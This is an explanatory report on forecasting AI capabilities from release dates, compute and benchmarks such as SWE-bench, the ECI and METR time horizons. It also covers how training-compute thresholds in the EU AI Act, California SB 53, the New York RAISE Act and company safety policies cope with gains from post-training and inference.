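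A model's release date helps predict its scores only because, over time, companies buy more compute, find better algorithms, and develop better post-training and scaffolds. A trend line fitted to scores and dates includes the effects of all of these, so it can be more accurate than a forecast from compute alone. But when the trend changes, the forecaster can't tell what caused the change.

### From a date to a rating to a score

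In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks in January 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked set of the SWE-bench bug-fixing tasks. Cybench consists of hacking challenges. RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning, and a score of 1 matches the human experts. The forecast used two formulas:

rating = a × date + b

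score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m × rating + n)))

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the votes. The researchers found the constants a, b, m and n by fitting the straight line only to models that were the best when they were released, and the S-shaped curve to every model they had tested.

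Before using this method, they compared it with five others on 38 older models and six question-and-answer tests. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
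|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a general-ability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The general-ability factor, which Ruan and colleagues extracted from many benchmark scores, gave the best results. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo rating instead because almost every leading model had one.

The table supports forecasting by date less strongly than it appears to. Used directly, the date did slightly worse than compute. In a separate comparison covering all the models, compute was clearly better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for the date, as one would expect since companies release small models alongside large ones. The tests also included few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months.

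For the agent forecasts, the team ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in a deliberately simple scaffold. The scaffold gave the models a command line, a Python session and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 percent of the SWE-bench bugs in this scaffold, compared with 62.2 percent in the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

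Scores from two scaffolds differed by 29 points, so the team made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from the simple scaffold, while the high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, the team had only METR's scores for eight models, which METR had obtained with little effort put into elicitation.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | 90 percent reached, low | 90 percent reached, high |
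|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | December 2026 (expert level) | – |

On SWE-bench Verified, better elicitation through scaffolding moved the forecast date for a 90 percent score forward by 22 months. The forecast dates were also very uncertain. For RE-Bench, the 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

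### What the agents scored

At the end of 2025, the best published results on SWE-bench Verified were Anthropic's 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latter with software that ran several attempts in parallel and chose among them. The high-elicitation forecast of 87 percent was five or six points too high. One possible reason is that the fitted curve assumed a perfect score was attainable, which makes predictions too high if some tasks are faulty.

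The low-elicitation forecast missed by much more, in the other direction. The benchmark's maintainers also test models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with only a command line, and Opus 4.5 fixed about 74 percent of the bugs there, 20 points above the forecast. Pimpale's team used a different scaffold, so the comparison is approximate, but the forecast was clearly too low. The forecasts implied that elaborate scaffolds would still add 33 points in January 2026, but by then they added perhaps 7. This fits the earlier suggestion that developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do.

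Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of Cybench challenges when given ten attempts at each. The high-elicitation forecast was 66 percent, but ten attempts is a generous allowance, so the result does not clearly show that the forecast was too low.

 

There is no direct RE-Bench outcome to compare with the 0.73. METR has since added the RE-Bench tasks to a larger suite that measures the length of task a model can complete, which is a different scale.

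For the best systems, a forecast made eleven months ahead without any information about compute came close to the actual result, even though the team had warned that its forecasts might be too cautious because its data mostly predated reasoning models. The team was much less accurate about what scaffolds would add.

### A 17-point miss on the capabilities index

Models get close to the maximum score on a single benchmark within a few years, so tracking longer trends requires a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the scores of record-setting reasoning models and other record-setting models. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and covers 13 models from September 2024 to June 2026. The line for the others rises 6 points a year and covers 10 models,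 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Suppose that a forecaster had extended the older trend from GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6. Claude Fable 5 came out 1.28 years later, in June 2026, so the forecast for that date would have been:

137.6 + 6 × 1.28 = 145.3

Fable 5 scored 162.5, about 17 points more than the older trend predicted. The gap was already about six points when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, because the reasoning trend then stood at 143.8. The reasoning trend's steeper slope added about ten more over the following 15 months. At 6 points a year, the older trend would not have reached Fable 5's score until early 2029.

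The newer line has done reasonably well since. No model released between Fable 5 and mid-August beat Fable 5's score, while the line rose by 2.5 points. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The line's forecast for early September, fitted only to models up to June, was 165.3. Differences of a point or two mean little, because published scores for the same model can differ by that much. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a 164, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it a 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical model in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable.

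Three OpenAI models show why it would have been hard to forecast capabilities from training compute in this period. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so the figures in the table are rough outside estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

| Model | Release | Training compute (estimate) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | About 4 × 10^25 FLOP, if OpenAI built it on GPT-4o | 142.7 |
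| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10^26 FLOP, if it used ten times GPT-4's compute | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |

On these estimates, GPT-4.5 used the most training compute and had the lowest score. The 90 percent intervals for GPT-4.5 and o1 don't overlap, so noise in the index is unlikely to explain the gap between their scores.

More pre-training improved GPT-4.5 about as much as it had improved earlier models. The model scored 8 points more than the latest GPT-4o and 2 points more than the trend for models of its kind. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning brought larger gains, however, with much less training compute. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several training runs had by then been much bigger than GPT-4's, but progress had still involved no very large jumps.

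### Eight curves and four measures

When the break in a trend is chosen in hindsight, the steeper line after it could be an accident of a few data points. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for this with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

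The mathematics index shows how such a scale works. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a that describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Fitting all the answers at once gives every model an ability score, even if the models took different tests.

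For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, in which t is time and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new slope with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if the data support it | A change of pace at an unspecified date |
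| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit by a fixed date |

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers tested each curve on data left out of the fit. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. Then they added the next model, refitted the curves, and continued this way to the end of the data. They compared the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

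Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Hindsight gave it some advantage, since the researchers drew the dividing line after reasoning models had appeared. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and they imply very different futures. The evidence for a faster pace is strong, but it doesn't show whether progress will hold at the new rate or keep accelerating.

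The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1, came out. In METR's data, it found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. If the April date is right, something else had started to speed up progress before o1.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting it best and no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so it excludes much of what people add after training. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML did not accelerate because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, so the result does not establish that those additions caused the acceleration elsewhere. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break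 in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

### Time horizons up to November 2026

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. To find it, METR estimates how long each task takes a person, runs each model on each task six times, and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. Most of the time estimates come from timing people who completed the tasks, and the rest from experts' judgement or from test runs made to check the tasks.

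A model's time horizon is an average over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the analysis in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. Of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more, only 5 had measured human times.

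| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show a faster recent trend, but the measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Testing the same models on the revised suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made progress since 2023 look about 20 percent faster.

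By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and a seven-month doubling time would have raised it to only about 7 hours by November 2026.

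Ajeya Cotra, whose compute-based forecast appeared at the start, now works at METR and has tried forecasting by date. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (95 percent interval: 5 to 66 hours). METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, which is close to the original forecast but was measured on different tasks.

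Some forecasts have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon less than a third as long.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis did not test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. If they were, the doubling time could be wrong too.

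Even a correct time horizon may not apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company differs from METR's tasks in content and grading, so the ratios don't isolate a flaw in the models. But they do show that a forecast of deployed performance based on test scores can be far off, even when the trend in scores is sound.

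### The case that compute still sets the pace

A trend over time can continue only as long as its causes do. If growth in compute has been the main cause, horizons will grow more slowly when companies can't keep increasing their spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this argument in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

It begins with two assumptions. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

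Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is effective compute. Algorithms, in turn, improve through experiments, which also need compute. If E is the compute spent on experiments, the rate of improvement is proportional to:

A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate soon settles at λ/β times that rate. Compute therefore contributes both to training the model and to finding the algorithms.

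If the two kinds of compute grow together, the result is:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

γ is the percentage change in the horizon for each 1 percent change in effective compute. Both the horizon and compute had grown at roughly constant rates until 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant as well. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

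The team estimates γ at 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold. The team estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so compute itself has to grow 3.9-fold.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. That rose to 95 percent when they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The trend levelled off slightly for the larger models, and the authors call the evidence limited.

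Their forecast used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

This is the best case for keeping compute in the forecast, since it explains why progress in algorithms might slow down too. But the trend since 2024 is hard to reconcile with this argument. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows tenfold a year. With γ and λ/β unchanged, total research compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold, but the team's own estimates for OpenAI show a roughly straight line up to 2025, without such a surge. Either algorithms became much more productive or a given amount of effective compute now produces a longer horizon. Reasoning models could have caused both, and the forecasting model leaves out the compute used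 to run them.

If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach one month, or about 167 working hours, around September 2027. The forecast date shifts by almost six years depending on whether the recent pace lasts or compute limits it.

The model also assumes that compute, not researchers, limits progress in algorithms, so it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without more hardware. If the model included human researchers as an input, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Including AI systems that did the research themselves could change the result much more.

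### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

Progress is also hard to split between compute and algorithms because some algorithms barely help small models but help large ones a great deal. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of add-ons, imagines a design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

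It is then unclear how to divide credit for the fourfold gain between the design and the extra compute, since there would be no gain without the design and hardly any without the compute. If many algorithms are like this, measured progress in algorithms partly reflects growth in compute and would slow if that growth slowed. That would strengthen the argument of Whitfill's team.

Davidson thinks the effect is real but small, because of how companies probably measure progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the measured gain is 3.3-fold. A fairer test for a world with fixed compute would be to train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Compute grows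 only a few-fold between such measurements, so it can't inflate the result much.

That reasoning works for a company that compares its models every year or so, but it is less reassuring for outside estimates that cover many years and a thousandfold increase in compute. Davidson's figures are also only illustrative, and he calls on companies to publish the real ones.

### Why the trend cannot be taken apart

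Suppose that progress on some scale comes from compute, algorithms and additions made at deployment, such as longer reasoning and better scaffolds. If each grows steadily, the slope of the trend is:

slope = γ × (c + a) + δ × d

c, a and d are the growth rates of the three, and γ and δ describe how much they matter. The data on dates and scores give only the total on the left. If the slope rises from 6 to 14 points a year, the extra 8 could come from better training, from longer reasoning, or from any mixture of them, and the line would look the same.

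The cause of the faster trend is hard to isolate because several factors changed together in 2024. Epoch AI lists more test-time compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of models that write out their reasoning, all within a few months. These factors also depend on one another, since reinforcement learning taught the models to use long reasoning well.

Testing makes the separation even harder, because METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model and checks that the model has enough tokens. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but each point on the chart combines a model with the scaffold and token budget of its time. To separate them, testers would have to run new models with old scaffolds and budgets, and old models with new ones. Developers would also have to train models using the new methods but the old amounts of compute.

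Only the companies can do that last part, and they have reasons to keep the results private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR saw the redacted material but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

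## Laws and company policies that use training compute as a trigger

Regulators know less about AI models than the companies do, and they have to decide which models need scrutiny before anyone can test them. Several laws on advanced AI use training compute to make that decision. Once a model's training passes a fixed number of operations, its developer must test it, report on it or publish a safety plan. Companies' early safety policies similarly required new tests each time compute had grown by a set factor. All these rules treat training compute as a sign of what the finished model can do.

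### Four legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the four. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that this number was unchanged as of July 2026, after a round of amendments. A model with such capabilities is classified as one "with systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

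The United States had set a higher threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had exceeded that threshold by the end of 2024, while about 20 appeared to have exceeded the EU's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

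California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test. Every developer above the compute threshold has some duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full safety framework.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with some cheaper models distilled from them. Later amendments replaced the cost test with a revenue test and brought the law close to California's. The revenue threshold is $500 million and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

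| Rule | Compute trigger | Does fine-tuning count? | Does use after release count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Unclear | No | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, as in California | No | Starts in January 2027 |

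A training compute threshold can miss the more capable of two models. By the rough estimates given earlier for OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 would be above the American threshold and o1 below it, although o1 scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both would be above the EU's threshold.

### What goes into the total

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. They should also count the computation used to generate training text, unless that text is public. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of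 the "teacher" model.

Generating training text adds little to a model's compute total. By the usual counting rule, a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so a trillion tokens take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.4 percent of the EU threshold. Leaving out the compute used to train the model that wrote the text can matter more. The 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on DeepSeek R1's answers did far better on the AIME mathematics exam than one trained directly by reinforcement learning, but its total would exclude the compute used to train R1.

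A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently do. Most techniques in the 2023 survey of add-ons took less than 1 percent, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took under 4 percent of the pre-training effort. An outside company could therefore turn an existing model into a much stronger reasoning model and stay well below the threshold.

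The guidelines also let a developer contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. As evidence it can submit forecasts of benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses", and the Commission strongly advises it to describe expected tool use as well. A benchmark forecast may be reliable for an average score, but it is much less reliable for a single dangerous skill, because few of the 46 tasks in the earlier re-analysis followed a simple curve. Expected tool use is even harder to forecast, because other people will build many of the tools.

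### Company tests timed by compute and by the calendar

Companies' first safety policies dealt with post-training progress more directly than the laws did. The companies measured growth in effective compute, and two of the three below also set a time limit to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute before new tests | Time before new tests |
|---|---|---|
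| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 (draft) | More than 2 times | No fixed period |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and elicitation progress |

Anthropic explained in 2024 that it used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of these later improvements.

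The policies also included safety buffers. Each company set its warning threshold below the dangerous level, so that a model would not pass that level between two rounds of tests. Anthropic's first buffer was a factor of six in effective compute, which is more than the fourfold gap between tests but leaves little room for add-ons. If add-ons improve tenfold a year, as Lifland's team tentatively estimates, they contribute a factor of about 1.8 in three months, and a model could gain a factor of 4 × 1.8, or about 7, between tests. The estimated tenfold gain from reasoning models would have exceeded the buffer on its own.

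Newer versions rely less on fixed multiples. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its schedule with a commitment to test its most powerful models regularly, using suitable scaffolds, and to test more often if progress speeds up. OpenAI's April 2025 version also requires assessments of agent systems that substantially advance the frontier, and of major changes in how an existing model is deployed. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, centers on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months.

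These changes make sense when capabilities can rise without new pre-training. They also leave more to the company's judgement, because outsiders can check a fourfold rule more easily than a promise to test "regularly".

### Ord's argument about thresholds

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what happens to compute thresholds if progress comes from inference, meaning the computation used to run a model. The argument depends on where companies use it. For models already in use, it goes as follows:

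1. A training-compute threshold picks out the most capable models only if capability follows training compute.
2. Test-time compute can replace some training compute. By an estimate that Ord cites, ten times the compute per task is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.
3. A model below the threshold can therefore perform like one above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more compute per task and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.
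4. Someone who cares about only a few important tasks can afford a very large increase, perhaps 100,000-fold.

The result in this example depends heavily on how much training compute a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases. If each is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3, the total is a factor of 81, and the model performs like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Ord's figure of 10^27 FLOP requires each tenfold increase to be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 5.6.

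Ord also acknowledges that the gains often stop after a few steps, though companies keep finding ways to extend them. For this reason Ord doesn't recommend abolishing thresholds. Models trained with the most compute benefit from longer reasoning too, so they are still likely to be the most capable.

The effects are less clear if companies use the extra reasoning to train new models. A model could write many proofs and programs, software could check them, and the developer could train the next model on the best ones. Pre-training compute could then start growing again, and the growth would count toward existing thresholds.

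In a more powerful version, the developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, over 29 million games against itself. The final version had a rating of 3,055 without searching through possible moves, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with search, far above any human's. Ord considers it unclear whether the method would work for language models, since the improvement might stop early or each cycle might take too long.

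The compute used in this cycle would count towards the EU's threshold, but Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market. A company could have far stronger models internally than anyone outside knew. The Commission's guidelines partly address this problem for models that a company intends to sell. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends.

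### Tests of the argument

Ruiloba Portilla examined both parts of Ord's argument in a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. If small models could outperform large ones just by reasoning for longer, that would undermine the proposal.

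The public data gave only limited support to the first part. Models with more training compute generally scored higher at any given token budget. Extra tokens made up for less training compute at close to the rate Ord assumed. On GPQA Diamond, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 14 times the tokens to get the same score. At that rate, 10,000 times the tokens would make up for a reduction of nearly 3,000 times in training compute. Ord's example is doubtful mainly because scores level off before token use grows that much. But the analysis did not cover repeated attempts with a checker, and the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time.

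Ruiloba Portilla found the second part harder to dismiss. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though estimates varied widely with the score and the method. Models also shrank by about 40 percent a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends. Both trends make it cheaper to generate the training text that the repeated cycle needs. The data can't show whether any company is running such a cycle.

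Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, treats the problem as already here and divides it into three gaps:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a model trained below the threshold can reach frontier performance with extra reasoning. The example is DeepSeek R1, which matched o1's reported results with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.
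- **Evaluation staleness:** tests with a fixed budget before release don't show what the model can do with a larger budget afterwards.
- **Reasoning opacity:** companies may hide a model's written reasoning from auditors, and even visible reasoning may not reflect what actually determined the answer.

R1 is a highly capable model that falls below the compute threshold, but reasoning only partly explains this. DeepSeek had also trained the base model very efficiently, and a compute threshold would miss such efficiency gains even if nobody used extra test-time compute. The evidence for the second gap is stronger, because models completed much longer tasks in AISI's hacking tests when given larger token budgets. The third gap makes models harder to audit, but it has less bearing on whether training compute predicts capability.

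Caparelli Piochi adds that agents' total inference compute can far exceed the training budget. This takes very heavy use. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so a 50-million-token task takes about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Nearly a million such tasks would use as much compute as R1's training.

### Why thresholds still have defenders

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. They proposed it as a first filter for finding models that need closer study, and warned against using it alone to decide which safety measures a model needs.

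A developer can estimate the total before training starts. The EU guidelines accept any reasonable method with an error of up to 30 percent, including this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. With 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, a developer would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, before any benchmark score is available.

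The burden is also limited. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests can't replace compute as the main trigger because tests can't cover every risk.

These are good reasons to use compute as a filter. If the filter flags a harmless model, the next stage of review can clear it. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, because a model below the threshold may never reach that stage. Developers also report the compute figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check them.

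Defenders of compute thresholds can also point out that add-ons still need a strong model to work with. Many of the most striking scaffold results used models at or near the frontier, which a threshold might well have covered already. One example is Google's Big Sleep, an agent that found a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) discuss this objection to their own argument for broader regulation in *Position*. They reply that add-ons still increase the number of people who can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the frontier doesn't advance.

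Large deployments need a lot of compute, too. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times the compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should devote roughly similar amounts of compute to training and running their models. A company that used less compute for training and relied on long reasoning would therefore still need many chips to serve millions of users. This is reassuring about harms that require scale, such as fraud against millions of people, but much less so about someone who needs a single difficult result, such as one working attack on a power grid.

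A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months, so models that are no longer exceptional start to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meanwhile, better methods let newer models below the threshold match older ones above it. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

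### Repairs and their costs

Lawmakers could set the threshold lower to allow for later gains. A tenfold allowance would lower the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP. That would have covered R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but it would also cover many harmless models and smaller developers. The right size for the allowance is unknown because the gains vary so much with the task and the model. The lowest combined gain calculated from the formula of Lifland's team was about 1,200-fold. An allowance that large would put the threshold below 10^22 FLOP, far less than it took to train GPT-3 in 2020.

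Ord suggests a narrower change, which would keep the 10^26 threshold for most models and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. This targets the right models, but regulators would have to define that kind of post-training. Leading developers now routinely build reasoning models, so the lower threshold could soon become the effective one.

Developers can account for unforeseen improvements by retesting models after release. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch agent leaderboards, research papers and public code, and retest their models when a new technique appears. The EU's guidelines already require developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks throughout each model's life. Retesting takes staff time and compute as long as the model is in use, and it can find a danger only after the public has access. By then,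 a company can still restrict a model it hosts, but it can't recall downloaded weights.

Tests before release can also use several compute budgets and strong scaffolds. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they will offer and test dangerous capabilities at that level. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. If testers gave each of AISI's 289 software and hacking tasks 50 million tokens, one pass would use about 14.5 billion tokens and cost about $145,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Reliable results need several passes.

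Even a large compute budget may not reveal the most a model can do, because some models keep improving when they run for longer than they ever did in training. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the budget. A declared budget is also of little use for an open model, because its users decide how long it runs.

Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that testers ask the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. Testers can answer this at a known cost, but the answer's accuracy depends on their assumptions about the actor.

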